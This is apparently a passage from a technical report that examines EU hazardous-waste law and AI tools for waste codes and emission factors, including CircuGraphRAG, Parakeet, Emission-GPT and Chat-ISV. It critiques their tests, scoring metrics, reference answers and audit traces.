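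The Court based its answer on proportionality. The main waste law requires governments to consider technical feasibility and economic viability as well as precaution. The judges concluded that the law cannot impose unreasonable technical or economic burdens on holders, so they limited the search to substances that may reasonably be found. The Advocate General warned more explicitly against too much caution. He wrote that if uncertainty alone were enough, every mirror entry would lead to a hazardous classification, and that a holder may not use the precautionary principle as an excuse for skipping the assessment.

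This differs from US law, under which a business may manage all its waste as hazardous without investigating. It also differs from the expected-cost calculation for the 1,000 drums, in which a 1 percent chance of hazard was enough to justify the hazardous label. That calculation assumed the company had to choose with the information it had, but in the EU a company that could reasonably learn more must do so first.

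The Court's compromise is persuasive, but it leaves "reasonably" undefined, and cheaper software may change what counts as reasonable. A small workshop can no longer so easily argue that going through hundreds of safety data sheets is an unreasonable burden. The proportionality argument remains stronger for sampling and laboratory work, which still cost money. The software could also reduce over-classification by finding evidence that a doubtful drum of waste is harmless.

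### Criminal penalties for mishandling hazardous waste

EU countries are now introducing tougher criminal laws under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/1203* (2024), which sets minimum rules on environmental crime. One of its offenses covers people who unlawfully collect, transport or treat hazardous waste, supervise such work, or arrange it as dealers or brokers. The quantity must be "non-negligible", but the directive gives no figure. Prosecutors do not have to prove harm to people or the environment if the waste is hazardous, but for other waste they must show that the conduct caused or was likely to cause death, serious injury or substantial environmental damage.

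The directive defines hazardous waste by its actual properties, so a drum of flammable paint remains hazardous even if it is labeled with the non-hazardous code 08 01 12. The directive does not list choosing a wrong code as an offense, but a wrong code can send the drum to a carrier or landfill that is not legally allowed to handle it.

The offense covers serious negligence as well as intent, but the directive's articles do not define serious negligence. A trace would help the defense if it showed that the company looked for the likely substances and had a person review the gaps, but it would help the prosecution if it showed that the search found nothing and the company shipped the drum as harmless anyway. Courts may treat deleting the trace as destruction of evidence, which can be an aggravating circumstance.

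For the intentional offense, national law must set a maximum prison sentence of at least five years, or at least ten if somebody dies. If a person in a leading position committed the offense for the company's benefit, the maximum fine for the company must be at least 5 percent of its worldwide turnover or €40 million. A company can also be liable if poor supervision by its leaders allowed an employee to commit an offense for its benefit. Prosecutors generally have at least five years to bring a case over an offense with a five-year maximum sentence, so a European company has reason to keep its traces longer than the three-year minimum in the US record rule.

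Software vendors cannot assume that only their customers face legal risk. The Italian prosecutors charged companies that had only analyzed the waste, and the directive requires countries to punish people who aid an offense. But a vendor that sold an ordinary tool in good faith is in a very different position from a laboratory accused of trafficking, and the Verlezza judgment did not address a case like the vendor's.

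A directive takes effect in criminal cases only through national law, and most countries missed the May 21, 2026 deadline. In July the European Commission opened infringement proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states for failing to report full transposition (*Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives*). Italy was not among them. Its new law, *Decreto legislativo 21 aprile 2026, n. 81*, published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale, took effect on June 2.

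Some of the delay has practical causes. APA-OTS's *Brennpunkt EUmweltstrafrecht* (2026) reported in September that Brigitte Rom of the Austrian justice ministry listed staffing, clear responsibilities and the fit with national criminal law among the difficulties. Portugal had still not transposed the directive on November 25 and was applying the rules from 2008, according to Observador's *Diretiva sobre criminalidade ambiental por transferir há seis meses* (2026). Companies in the late countries still face criminal risk under existing national law, as the Verlezza defendants did when they faced trafficking charges in Italy years before the new directive existed.

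## A waste knowledge graph whose answers can be traced

CircuGraphRAG answers questions for people who want to reuse industrial waste, using a knowledge graph to look up the answers. Zhao and colleagues, most of whom work at a Singapore government research agency, posted it as a preprint in June 2025. They write that experts and regulators "can audit exactly how the system arrived at" a waste code or an emission factor. Their published traces show how a question became a database query, and they reveal some failed searches. But the graph contains codes that conflict with the official lists, including one for waste paint, and an answer with a trace can still contain one of these codes.

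The system mainly helps factories find users for their by-products. A steelworks might look for a cement plant to take its slag. The search depends on crosswalks, because wastes, products and factories each have their own official list.

### What the graph contains

Zhao and colleagues started with 3,896 entries from the waste treatment and recycling part of ecoinvent, a licensed database of industrial processes and their environmental effects. They linked each entry to codes in eight classification systems. Four of these matter for the tests:

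| System | What it classifies | Example from the tests |
|---|---|---|
| European Waste Catalogue (EWC), an older name for the EU's List of Waste | Wastes | 08 01 21 |
| NACE | Economic activities in the EU | 38.21 |
| Classification of Products by Activity (CPA) | Products, by the activity that makes them | 38.21.50 |
| Harmonized System (HS) | Goods in international trade | 8103.30 |

The finished graph has 117,380 nodes and 753,145 edges, or about 30 nodes for each ecoinvent entry. The main nodes are providers, which produce a waste or by-product; receivers, which take it; and resources, the materials themselves. An edge might link a resource to its waste code or to its GWP100, a measure of warming over 100 years used as the emission factor.

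Like the official lists, the graph describes kinds of waste and not the contents of a particular drum.

To fill gaps in the existing crosswalks, Zhao and colleagues used vector search to suggest codes with similar descriptions. They flagged these inferred codes for experts to validate. The paper doesn't give the number of inferred codes or the number that an expert had validated.

### From a question to a query

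Suppose a workshop asks the system who can take its waste paint. An LLM first picks out the important terms and decides whether the user is looking for a provider or a receiver. The software then converts the question into a vector of 384 numbers and compares it with the stored vector for each candidate. It multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results:

score(*q*, *e*) = *q*₁*e*₁ + *q*₂*e*₂ + … + *q*₃₈₄*e*₃₈₄

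The highest-scoring candidates go forward. Some candidate always ranks first, even if nothing in the graph resembles the question, so a good trace would record the candidates' scores as well as their names.

The next step is template matching. The system has a library of 18 query templates with blanks for details such as a code or the name of a waste. For example, one template finds all receivers for a given waste. The LLM selects every template that fits the question and fills in the blanks. If it selects more than one, it also decides whether to keep only the results they share, pool all the results, or chain the templates so that the results of one become the input of the next.

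The software runs the merged query on the graph using SPARQL, a standard query language for graphs of this type. By default, it keeps the five results with the lowest emissions, and the LLM writes an answer from them.

An LLM therefore makes decisions before the database search, when it can choose the wrong template, and after it, when it can misreport the results. The search itself is ordinary software and is the part of the process an auditor can check most easily.

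If the query finds nothing, the system tells the user and then gives a fallback answer. Zhao and colleagues intend the wording to make clear that the details in that answer did not come from the graph.

### Six questions and three models

The main test had six questions, of which the first three asked for a single fact and the other three required several steps through the graph. Zhao and colleagues tested three models that anyone can download: Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, Qwen's QwQ-32B, and a Llama model that DeepSeek trained further to reason step by step. Each model answered in three ways: alone, with a simple form of RAG that retrieves the pieces of text closest to the question, and with CircuGraphRAG. The table gives the scores with CircuGraphRAG, on a scale from 0 to 1.

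| Question | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resource has EWC code 08 01 21 and HS code 8103.30? | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Which provider with NACE code 38.21 produces waste cement? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| What is the lowest GWP100 among receivers with NACE code 38.22? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Which CPA code covers everything that NACE 38.21 providers produce? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Which receiver of CPA 38.21.50 products can also supply the waste polystyrene market? | 1 | 1 | 0.46 |
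| Which provider of EWC 07 02 13 waste can also receive aluminum scrap? | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The system got a perfect score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and question, and a zero in 6. Qwen got five of the perfect scores. Alone or with simple RAG, the models never scored above 0.08. The graph clearly helped on these questions, but the result depended heavily on which model wrote the query.

Six questions are also very few, and they all start from codes or names already in the graph. None describes a waste and asks for its code, as the workshop with the drum needs to do.

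Zhao and colleagues also report that the system halved response time and used 16 percent fewer tokens (the chunks of text that models process) "in representative tasks". The token saving comes from Qwen's answer to the first question. CircuGraphRAG used more tokens than simple RAG in the other 17 combinations of model and question, partly because it calls the LLM three times for each answer, but it was faster in ten of the 18. The overhead is small, usually under 2,000 tokens and never more than nine seconds, and two of the three calls produce the choices that make the trace worth reading.

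### A score that rewards short answers

The scores are hard to interpret because they measure overlap in wording. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in the model's answer and a reference answer, with other words allowed in between. If this sequence has *L* words, the model's answer has *C* and the reference has *R*, then precision is *L*/*C* and recall is *L*/*R*. The final score, F1, is their harmonic mean, 2*L*/(*C* + *R*).

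This formula lowers the scores of long answers even if they are correct. In a separate example, the question was which category of solid waste polyurethane belongs to, and the reference answer was "Construction and demolition wastes". With CircuGraphRAG, Llama gave those four words plus "industrial". With simple RAG, it named the same two categories in 33 words. Zhao and colleagues mark both answers as correct, but by their formula the first would score 0.89 and the second 0.22.

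The effect is even stronger in the main test. The reference answer to the first question is "Waste paint". Llama on its own scored 0.031, which corresponds to a 62-word answer containing one of those two words. Containing both in the right order would have raised the score only to 0.0625. The low baseline scores therefore aren't enough to conclude that the baseline answers were wrong. Some certainly were, because none of the six baseline answers printed for the fourth question gives the reference code.

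Scoring waste codes causes a different problem. Suppose the right code is 08 01 11* and a model answers 08 01 12, which would send hazardous paint away as non-hazardous waste. If the scoring software splits the codes at the spaces, two of the three parts match and the answer scores 0.67. If the codes have no spaces, the same answer scores 0, and so does a code that doesn't exist. A better test would count exact matches and, separately, how often the system gave hazardous waste a non-hazardous code.

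Partial scores are ambiguous too. The 0.5 on the second question could mean that the model named the right plant in slightly different words, or that it named a different plant with a similar name.

### Templates, repeated runs and the limits of replay

Zhao and colleagues tested how much the templates matter by repeating a single-fact question under three conditions. With the full templates, Llama and Qwen answered correctly. According to the text, DeepSeek did too, but the results table shows only a slash for it. With partial hints, such as the names of the fields, Llama and Qwen still succeeded and DeepSeek failed. Without templates, all three failed.

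One question is weak evidence, and these models are now old. Newer ones may well write such queries without help, but the templates also make the trace easier to read. An expert can check 18 fixed patterns once, and an auditor who later sees "Query 17" in a trace knows what the software searched for. If the LLM wrote a new query each time, somebody would have to read every one. However, a vague or unusual question may fit none of the templates, which Zhao and colleagues list among the system's main weaknesses.

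They also ran a single-fact question five times with each model and compared the template choices and the merged queries. DeepSeek produced the same structures every time. For Llama and Qwen, the exact-match rate was 60 percent at both stages, although the meaning of the outputs stayed similar. The paper doesn't explain whether 60 percent means three of the five runs agreed or six of the ten possible pairs of runs did. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, which makes their output vary. A lower temperature would probably have produced more matches.

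This limits what an auditor can learn from a replay. If an inspector repeats the workshop's question a year later and the system chooses different templates, that would not prove that somebody had altered the record, because Llama and Qwen varied within a single test. A matching replay would not prove that the answer was right either. DeepSeek was perfectly consistent on the repeated question but got a perfect score on only one of the six test questions.

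The inspector can avoid most of this variation by running the saved query directly, without the LLM. To do this, the inspector needs the full text of the final query from the trace and the operator's copy of the graph from that day. The query should return the same nodes and edges, which would confirm what the system retrieved. A person would still have to judge whether the LLM had chosen suitable templates for the question.

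Outsiders can't yet try this with CircuGraphRAG. Zhao and colleagues promised that when their paper is published, they will release their code and the data they are free to share, but the paper still seems to be only a preprint. No published reply to it seems to have appeared.

### What the published traces reveal

An appendix contains traces for two questions. One of them is the fourth question in the test, about the CPA code for everything that NACE 38.21 providers produce. The three models took different routes:

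| Model | Chain of queries | What the query found | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | From the NACE code to providers, then to their resources, then to CPA codes | 382150 | 382150, as in the reference |
| Llama | From the NACE code to the name of a resource, then to a CPA code | Nothing | Possibly 38 |
| DeepSeek | From the NACE code to information about providers, then to a CPA code | Nothing | 37.20 |

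An auditor can see from the trace that Llama's and DeepSeek's codes are fallback answers, and can discard them without knowing anything about product codes. The auditor can also see that the fault is in those two models' queries, which missed the necessary edges. The graph contained those edges, because Qwen found the code.

An empty result therefore shows only that one query found nothing. Another query might still find the code.

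Both fallback answers disclose that the query returned no results, and DeepSeek adds that it is using general knowledge. But DeepSeek's last line gives only the answer, CPA code 37.20, so anyone who copies that line into a form loses the warning. A system for regulated work should leave the code field empty when the search fails and put any guess in a separate comment. Fallback codes can be very wrong. Across the six baseline answers to this question, the models gave NACE 38.21 six different meanings, including aircraft rental, semiconductor manufacturing and bicycle manufacturing.

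The printed traces still fall short of a subgraph trace. They show which templates the model chose and how it merged them, but they omit the final SPARQL text and the nodes and edges the query returned. Even the statement that the query returned 382150 comes from Qwen's answer, not from a record made by the retrieval software.

The polyurethane traces are simpler. All three models chose the same template, which looks up information about a named material, and classified polyurethane under construction and demolition wastes. Simple RAG also retrieved the right line and gave the same category, so the graph queries added little accuracy for an easy lookup like this.

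### Checking the reference answers

Zhao and colleagues checked their reference answers against official coding guidelines and their own graph, and revised the answers or the graph when they found a disagreement. This ensures that a good query can find the reference answer, but several errors appear to remain.

The first question is which resource has EWC code 08 01 21 and HS code 8103.30, and the reference answer is waste paint. In the European Commission's list, however, 08 01 21* is waste paint or varnish remover. The paper also omits the asterisk, which marks hazardous waste. Waste paint has the mirror entries 08 01 11* (hazardous) and 08 01 12 (non-hazardous). Paint remover has no non-hazardous entry, so a workshop that relied on the link between paint and 08 01 21 would have to treat even harmless latex paint as hazardous.

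The trade code is further from "waste paint". The World Customs Organization's *Harmonized System* lists 8103.30 under tantalum, a metal, with the label "Waste and scrap". Japan Tariff Association's *web EXPORT STATISTICAL* (2026) gives the full entry as "Tantalum, waste and scrap". A model that followed the official lists would have reported that the two codes describe different things, but Qwen and DeepSeek got perfect scores for answering "waste paint".

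Text similarity could explain both errors. "Waste paint" shares two words with "waste paint or varnish remover", and the label "Waste and scrap" doesn't mention tantalum, so the software would have to read the heading above it to find the word. One reply in the appendix refers to an "NLP derived EWC" and an "NLP derived HScode" in the retrieved text, so the graph seems to mark some of its waste and trade codes as inferred by natural language processing (NLP). This marking doesn't appear in the two sets of CircuGraphRAG traces.

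The polyurethane question has no single correct category because it doesn't give the source of the waste. Users of the European Commission's list must start with that source. Polyurethane scrap from a plastics factory could be 07 02 13, waste plastic. Plastic from a demolished building is 17 02 03 if it is not contaminated, while insulation foam has the mirror entries 17 06 03* and 17 06 04. Qwen and DeepSeek, answering on their own, both explained that the category depends on where the polyurethane came from, but Zhao and colleagues marked them wrong.

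Llama's answer without retrieval was much worse. It gave the code 17 04 07* and the label "Polyurethane waste". The real 17 04 07 is for mixed metals and has no asterisk. Llama also called the waste non-hazardous, although the asterisk marks hazardous waste. An automatic check against the official list would have caught the false label.

### Codes that change their meaning

Zhao and colleagues warn that confusing NACE codes 38.21 and 38.22 could put a company out of compliance. The difference is important in NACE Rev. 2, where the code-lookup website World of Taxonomy lists 38.21 as the treatment and disposal of non-hazardous waste. The Swiss Federal Statistical Office's *382100 Treatment and disposal of non-hazardous waste* includes incinerators for such waste, even if they generate electricity. The office's *3822 Treatment and disposal of hazardous waste* places hazardous waste under 38.22.

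However, the new edition, NACE Rev. 2.1, redefines these codes. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/137* (2023), it generally applies to statistics for periods from January 1, 2025, and to EU waste statistics from January 1, 2026. Code 38.21 is now materials recovery and 38.22 is energy recovery, and neither separates hazardous from non-hazardous waste. A municipal incinerator that was correctly classified under 38.21 now belongs under 38.22 if it recovers energy, or under 38.31 if it doesn't.

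The reference answer to the second question lists the incinerator under code 38.21, which fits the old edition of NACE. The paper never specifies the edition, although it was published five months after the new one began to apply. A company that asked the system about "NACE 38.21" today might be looking for recycling plants but get incinerators, even though the query ran correctly and the trace showed no error.

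The EU's environmental data network avoids this by keeping both editions in one code list for industrial sites and writing the new codes in a different format, such as E.38.22, so that users can tell them apart (Eionet, 2025).

Waste codes change as well. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Decision amending Decision 2000/532/EC* (2025) adds entries for waste from battery recycling, including the mirror entries 10 08 21* and 10 08 22 for slag from lithium-based batteries. EUWID's *New battery waste codes to become mandatory from November 2026* reports that companies had until November 9, 2026 to update their permits and documents. A graph built on the older list can't return the new codes, and its nearest match might be a code that was correct before the change.

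### Answers that don't fit together

Some of the reference answers look doubtful even without checking the official lists. According to the second, a provider with NACE code 38.21 produces waste cement. According to the fourth, everything such providers produce belongs in the category "Pellets of municipal waste", which would make waste cement a kind of municipal waste pellet. The fifth mentions "polystyrene terephthalate", which seems to mix up polystyrene and polyethylene terephthalate (PET). According to the sixth, a plant that treats wastewater from solar-cell production accepts aluminum scrap. Somebody who knows the industry would probably question all of these, but scoring answers against the references can't reveal problems in the references themselves.

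The text gives the emission figure, the lowest GWP100 among receivers with NACE code 38.22, as 0.008930631 and describes it as correct, but the list of reference answers gives 0.008826959. Neither figure has a unit. Although they differ by only about 1.2 percent, an answer with the first number could not have earned a perfect score against the second. One may be a misprint, or the two may come from different versions of the graph.

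Readers can't settle the matter by looking up the original value. Zhao and colleagues state that the paper discloses none of ecoinvent's actual numbers because of its license, so the printed figures should not be ecoinvent's own. A regulator without a license would have the same problem with a real trace, which might lead to an emission factor that the regulator has no right to open. An operator who wants auditable traces needs permission to show inspectors the relevant values.

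When Qwen answered this question on its own, it got a recall of 0.5, probably because the scoring software split the reference number at the decimal point and gave Qwen credit for the zero in front of it.

### What each edge needs to record

In the waste paint example, the workshop would get the code for paint remover, 08 01 21, even if the LLM chose the right template, the software ran the query correctly, and the answer faithfully repeated what the graph contained. An auditor who followed the trace would reach an edge that joins "waste paint" to that code, and could reasonably take it for an official fact. The trace therefore also has to include the provenance of that edge.

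| What the edge should record | Entry for the waste paint edges | What a reviewer could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Official label, with the headings above it | "Waste and scrap", under "Tantalum" | The trade code is for a metal |
| Hazard marking | Asterisk on 08 01 21* | The code always means hazardous waste |
| Origin of the link | Text similarity, if that is how it arose, with the score | No official table supports the link |
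| Edition of each list | The edition in force when somebody made the link | A later edition may have changed the code |
| Validation | Name and date, or "not validated" | An expert may never have looked at it |

The first two entries can be copied automatically from the official lists, and they would probably have been enough to expose both errors. They would also help the LLM, which may not recognize the number 8103.30 on its own but might flag the error if given the word "tantalum".

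An edge's origin matters more as chains get longer. If each inferred edge had a 90 percent chance of being right and errors were independent, a chain of three would be entirely right only about 73 percent of the time (0.9³ = 0.729). The real error rate in CircuGraphRAG is unknown, so it would be prudent to treat an answer as no more reliable than the weakest edge behind it, and to send any "not hazardous" label that depends on an unvalidated edge to a person.

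Experts don't need to check all three-quarters of a million edges in the graph, because most have nothing to do with waste codes. If each of the 3,896 ecoinvent entries has one waste code and an expert spends two minutes checking it, the work would take about 130 hours. That is a modest amount of work for a tool that many companies might use, although the expert would have to repeat part of it whenever the official list changed.

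This kind of check would not fix every edge. The expert could correct the link from waste paint to paint remover, but could not give polyurethane a single code, or choose between 08 01 11* and 08 01 12 for all waste paint. For such materials the graph should store every possible code with the condition for using it, such as the source of the waste or its solvent content. The system would have to ask the workshop which condition applies and record the reply in the trace.

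## Tools that choose emission factors

A company that reports its carbon footprint has to estimate emissions it cannot measure, such as those from making the paint its workshop buys. It multiplies the amount of each purchase or activity (*a*) by an emission factor (*f*) and adds up the results:

footprint = *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*f*ₙ

The arithmetic is simple, but choosing the emission factors is harder because somebody has to match every purchase to one of thousands of entries in a factor database. This is a classification task, like choosing a waste code, except that often no official list determines which entry is right.

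Choosing emission factors by hand is also slow. *Criteria for Credible AI-assisted Carbon Footprinting Systems* (Ulissi, Dumit and colleagues, 2025) reports that an expert needs at least ten minutes per material and that large companies often buy more than 10,000 materials. At that rate, one company's list would take more than 1,600 hours. The researchers work for Watershed, a carbon-accounting firm that sells software for this job.

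### Two footprints for the same pears

In this illustrative example, a canteen buys 1,000 kg of pears at an invented price of $3 per kilogram. The two emission factors are real. CO2e (carbon dioxide equivalent) is a unit that combines different greenhouse gases.

| Database entry | Factor | Calculation | Footprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pear production", China, in ecoinvent | 0.31 kg CO2e per kg | 1,000 kg × 0.31 | 310 kg |
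| "Fruit and Tree Nut Farming" in EPA's model of the US economy | 0.5 kg CO2e per dollar | $3,000 × 0.5 | 1,500 kg |

The second footprint is almost five times the first, although both matches are plausible. The ecoinvent factor is process-based, which means researchers added up the emissions from growing and distributing Chinese pears, but the canteen's pears may come from somewhere else. The EPA factor is spend-based, which means it is a whole sector's emissions divided by the sector's output in dollars. Pears and almonds therefore get the same factor, and if the canteen paid twice as much for the same fruit, its calculated footprint would double. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns that sector-level factors can mislead in sectors with varied products.

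An auditor needs the trace to record the name of the database entry, the database and its version, the region, the unit and the value of the emission factor. If the trace recorded only "pears: 1,500 kg", the auditor could not check the choice of factor.

### How Parakeet picks a factor

In *Emission Factor Recommendation for Life Cycle Assessments with Generative AI*, Balaji, Ebrahimi and colleagues describe Parakeet, a RAG tool for choosing emission factors. Most of them work at Amazon, but they note that the methods are for research and do not indicate how Amazon calculates footprints in its business.

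One example is the purchasing entry "FAC.WRC.OAL0508IN9.GRU - Combina o chave". Vector search handles such codes badly, so an LLM first rewrites the entry in plain language as a combination wrench for use in warehouses. Vector search can also go wrong with ordinary words. For example, a search for "macbook" gives the fruit "apple" a high score.

The software then runs a vector search with the new description and shortlists the ten closest database entries. For the wrench, the top result was "Motor Vehicle Supplies and New Parts Merchant Wholesalers" and the second was "Saw Blade and Handtool Manufacturing". Finally, the LLM reads the shortlist, recommends one entry and writes a justification. It chose the second and wrote that this sector makes hand tools such as wrenches. A reviewer who sees the whole list can tell that the LLM did not choose the top search result.

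Parakeet never answers "no match" when it uses spend-based factors, because those databases cover the whole economy and include "miscellaneous" sectors. Process-based databases have gaps. For example, Ecoinvent has entries for pears and oranges but none for plums or grapefruit. Parakeet should answer "no match" in these cases, and also when an entry covers only part of the production process. "Carrot production" is not an acceptable match for carrot juice because it omits the emissions from juicing.

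The reviewer sees the original text, the rewritten description, the recommended factor and the rest of the shortlist. They can choose a different factor, reject all of them, mark the purchase description as unclear or answer "not sure". Showing the rewritten description is a good design choice because if the LLM misreads an abbreviation at the start, all ten candidates may belong to the wrong product, and a reviewer who saw only the candidates might still choose one.

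### A test in which declining would have scored higher

Balaji and colleagues tested Parakeet on six sets of purchases and products, using Claude 3 Sonnet, now an old model, as the LLM. Three people judged each item, and the majority answer became the reference.

| Dataset | Type of factor | First choice correct | Correct answer on the shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| City of Austin invoices | Spend-based | 93.5% | 98.8% |
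| Katana ML invoices | Spend-based | 97.1% | 100% |
| Office and warehouse purchases | Spend-based | 90.9% | 98.1% |
| Heavy equipment | Spend-based | 82.2% | 93.5% |
| Food.com ingredients | Process-based | 71.0% | 72.9% |
| Grocery packaging | Process-based | 82.2% | 89.2% |

In the food test, only 354 of the 1,956 ingredients had a valid factor in the reference answers. Parakeet was right for 71 percent of all the ingredients, while a tool that always answered "no match" would have been right for about 82 percent. That tool would be useless for finding factors, whereas Parakeet picked the reference factor for 98.1 percent of the 354. About 93 percent of Parakeet's 567 errors were factors for ingredients that should have had none, such as the factor for grapes when the ingredient was wine. It gave a wrong factor for roughly a third of the ingredients without a valid one, even though the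 prompt had told the LLM to choose only entries that covered every process.

The reference answers are not fully independent of Parakeet, because the judges saw its recommendation and shortlist. Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that the judges might have answered differently if they had seen the whole database. The judges agreed with each other 94.5 percent of the time on the food data, but some of that agreement may come from having seen the same suggestion. The judges also made mistakes. For "lime peel", Parakeet correctly answered "no match", while the human answer was the factor for limes.

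People working unaided may do worse. One researcher, new to the field, matched 55 items by hand in about four hours and later disagreed with 40 percent of the earlier choices he rechecked. Parakeet took 11 to 17 seconds and cost one to four cents per item. The team processed 8,000 items a day automatically, or 2,000 with six people reviewing them. Balaji and colleagues still recommend human review for items that matter to a decision or account for a lot of emissions.

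Declining to answer has a different effect here than in waste classification, where a workshop can treat an unclassified drum as hazardous for the time being. If a company cannot find an emission factor for wine and leaves the line blank, the wine counts as zero in the total. Even the factor for grapes would be more accurate. An approximate factor with a visible warning is therefore often better than a gap, as long as the warning stays with the number.

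In Watershed's commercial tool, one LLM always proposes a factor and a second scores the match without seeing the first one's reasoning, according to the supplement to *Evaluation Criteria for AI-Assisted Product Carbon Footprinting Systems* (Ulissi, Dumit and colleagues, 2026). In Watershed's own tests, experts accepted 91.2 percent of matches for clear descriptions but only 59.7 percent for vague ones such as "plastic part". Of the matches the second LLM rated highest, 0.3 percent were wrong, compared with 2.1 percent when a model graded its own work. *Quality-Aware Automation for LCI Database Mapping*, a study of this design, found that reviewing the 20 percent of items with the worst scores would catch 67 percent of all errors.

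### Official values and traceable papers

Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) built Emission-GPT, a Chinese system for air pollution and greenhouse gases, on 10,332 documents and demonstrated its emission factor tool on vehicle exhaust. The LLM asks the user for details such as vehicle type, fuel, emission standard and region. The system then searches official guidelines before other sources and recommends any matching value it finds there without further evaluation.

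In the second stage, it searches research papers and public databases and grades each factor from A (4 points) to D (1 point) on four criteria. The score is a weighted sum:

score = 0.35 × data representativeness + 0.35 × method + 0.20 × sample + 0.10 × authority

A factor with grades A, B, C and A, in that order, scores 0.35 × 4 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.10 × 4 = 3.25. The system recommends the five highest-scoring factors. An auditor can recalculate a score and dispute a particular grade, which is hard to do with a model's statement that a source is "reliable".

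The first stage admits an official value automatically, even if it is old, but authority counts for only a tenth of the score in the second stage. Automatic admission suits a company that must follow a particular guideline. A company that wants the most accurate estimate may prefer a recent measurement, and it can compare the two because the system shows both.

Eight experts scored Emission-GPT's answers to 15 questions about emissions in general. Its average scores were 4.37 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.66 for citations, ahead of GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. Ye and colleagues also demonstrate the factor tool with a worked example, but they report no test of its accuracy, so it cannot be compared with Parakeet's.

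Chat-ISV, a system for the steel industry, answers questions about volatile organic compounds (VOCs), a group of air pollutants, and traces its answers to passages in research papers. Su, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable Knowledge Graph Reasoning Enables LLM-Assisted Decision Support for Industrial VOCs*, used an LLM to turn 382 papers into a knowledge graph with 27,180 nodes and 81,779 edges. In the first version, 57 percent of the nodes had no connection to any other. The team reduced this to 4.08 percent by removing redundant nodes and by adding a node for each passage and linking it to everything the passage mentions.

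These links let a user trace an answer back to the original text. For example, the system retrieved a passage that gives 11.14 grams of hydrocarbons other than methane per ton of sinter (iron ore prepared for the blast furnace). A "mentions" link is weak evidence because it shows only that a passage contains both "sintering" and "benzene", and the passage might say that sintering emits no benzene. Su and colleagues accept this loss of precision in return for better traceability. If the graph has no answer, the system searches the papers directly and then general sources, so the trace should show which of the three an answer came from.

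Four experts each rated answers to the same 100 questions. Of the 400 ratings, 284 were "fully correct", 107 "largely correct" and 9 "seriously wrong". Su and colleagues report a precision of 96.93 percent, which is 284 / (284 + 9) and leaves out the 107 "largely correct" ratings. The share of fully correct ratings was 71 percent, and about 60 percent in a second test on broader environmental topics. An answer that is largely correct but omits a key detail may be unusable for somebody who needs a number for a report.

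### When experts accept more than one answer

All these accuracy figures depend on someone knowing the right answer, and in life cycle assessment, which estimates the environmental effects of products, often nobody does. Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA*, cite estimates for bioenergy that range from −56 to 163 grams of CO2e per megajoule, depending on which processes and soil effects the analyst includes. They also note that the field has no accepted procedure for settling disagreements between experts.

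Seventeen experienced practitioners judged answers from 11 LLMs to 22 tasks. In 37 percent of cases, the reviewer found inaccurate or misleading information. The rate was 25 percent for the best models and 62.5 percent for the worst, DeepSeek-R1, although the survey displayed DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in a confusing way. Some models invented up to 40 percent of their citations.

The 37 percent is a poor guide to current tools because these models are old and were tested without retrieval. The yes-or-no question was also strict, because one error was enough to fail an otherwise good answer. A more lasting problem is that few answers had more than one reviewer, so Donaldson and colleagues could not measure how often experts agreed. Watershed's tests give some indication, since its experts accepted at least two matches for more than a third of the items.

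If several factors are defensible, a trace can show which alternatives the system considered, so that others can contest the company's choice, but it cannot prove that the choice was right. In the pear example, an auditor who saw both entries could ask why the canteen used a spend-based factor when it knew the weight of the pears. A supplier could object that its orchard is not in China. Without the rejected entries in the trace, both would have to search the database themselves to learn that an alternative existed.

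A reviewer can also use the alternatives to find the choices that most affect the total. For each purchase, the reviewer can multiply the amount by the difference between the highest and lowest plausible factors, then sort the purchases by the result, largest first. For the pears, the result is 1,500 − 310 = 1,190 kg. The candidate factors for a box of screws might differ 20-fold and still change the total by less than a kilogram.

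A carbon footprint total can be plausible even when the steps behind it contain errors that cancel out. *PCFBench* (2026), a benchmark that Watershed researchers published in August, tested eight LLMs on product carbon footprints. The strongest came within a factor of two of the declared total for 77 percent of products when estimating it directly. When the models built the footprint step by step, that share fell to between 37 and 58 percent, and only 45 to 75 percent of the results obeyed conservation of mass, meaning that the materials going into a product added up to what came out. Krishna Rao, one of the researchers, told Trellis that users "have to understand the intermediate steps" (*Why AI carbon footprinting tools are prone to misleading results*).

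Ulissi and colleagues argue in their 2025 criteria that auditors should validate the system as a whole rather than check it line by line. They warn that repetitive reviews of the thousands of choices an AI tool makes could cost companies millions of dollars. They would accept an audit trail for a sample of items. Their own tool keeps full traces, but Watershed uses them mainly for debugging and would provide them to verifiers case by case.

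Nobody can read every trace, and a sample is enough to estimate an error rate, but a customer who disputes one product's footprint needs the trace for that product. Complete traces also help with systematic faults, as in the toluene example. Watershed's tool once matched packaged beef to products such as tofu because its instructions gave too much weight to how processed a food was. Since storing text is cheap, it makes sense to keep all the traces and read a sample.

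### Why the lowest factor is often a mistake

By default, CircuGraphRAG keeps the five results with the lowest emissions. This is reasonable for real alternatives, such as five plants that could take the same waste. But it is a mistake when the results are possible descriptions of one purchase, because the system then favors whichever description understates the emissions most.

Suppose that a product's true emission factor is 10 and that each candidate in the database is equally likely to show 5, 10 or 15 because of errors in the data or the match. A candidate chosen at random would average 10. If the system instead takes the lowest of five independent candidates, the chance that it gets a 5 is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87 percent, and the average result is 5.7. With ten candidates the average falls to 5.1, so a more thorough search makes the understatement worse.

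Real errors are not this symmetrical, because many of the known ones make the factor too low. An entry that leaves out a production step, such as grapes in place of wine or carrots in place of carrot juice, usually has lower emissions than a complete one. In ecoinvent, "melon production" leaves out the transport to customers that "market for melon" includes. Sorting by emissions from lowest to highest would move such incomplete entries to the top.

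Choosing between real alternatives does not entirely remove the problem. *Trading Engagement for Sustainability* (2026) studies a shop recommender that re-ranks products by model-estimated footprints. A product can rise because it is cleaner or because the model underestimated its footprint, so the top products will include more underestimates than a random selection would.

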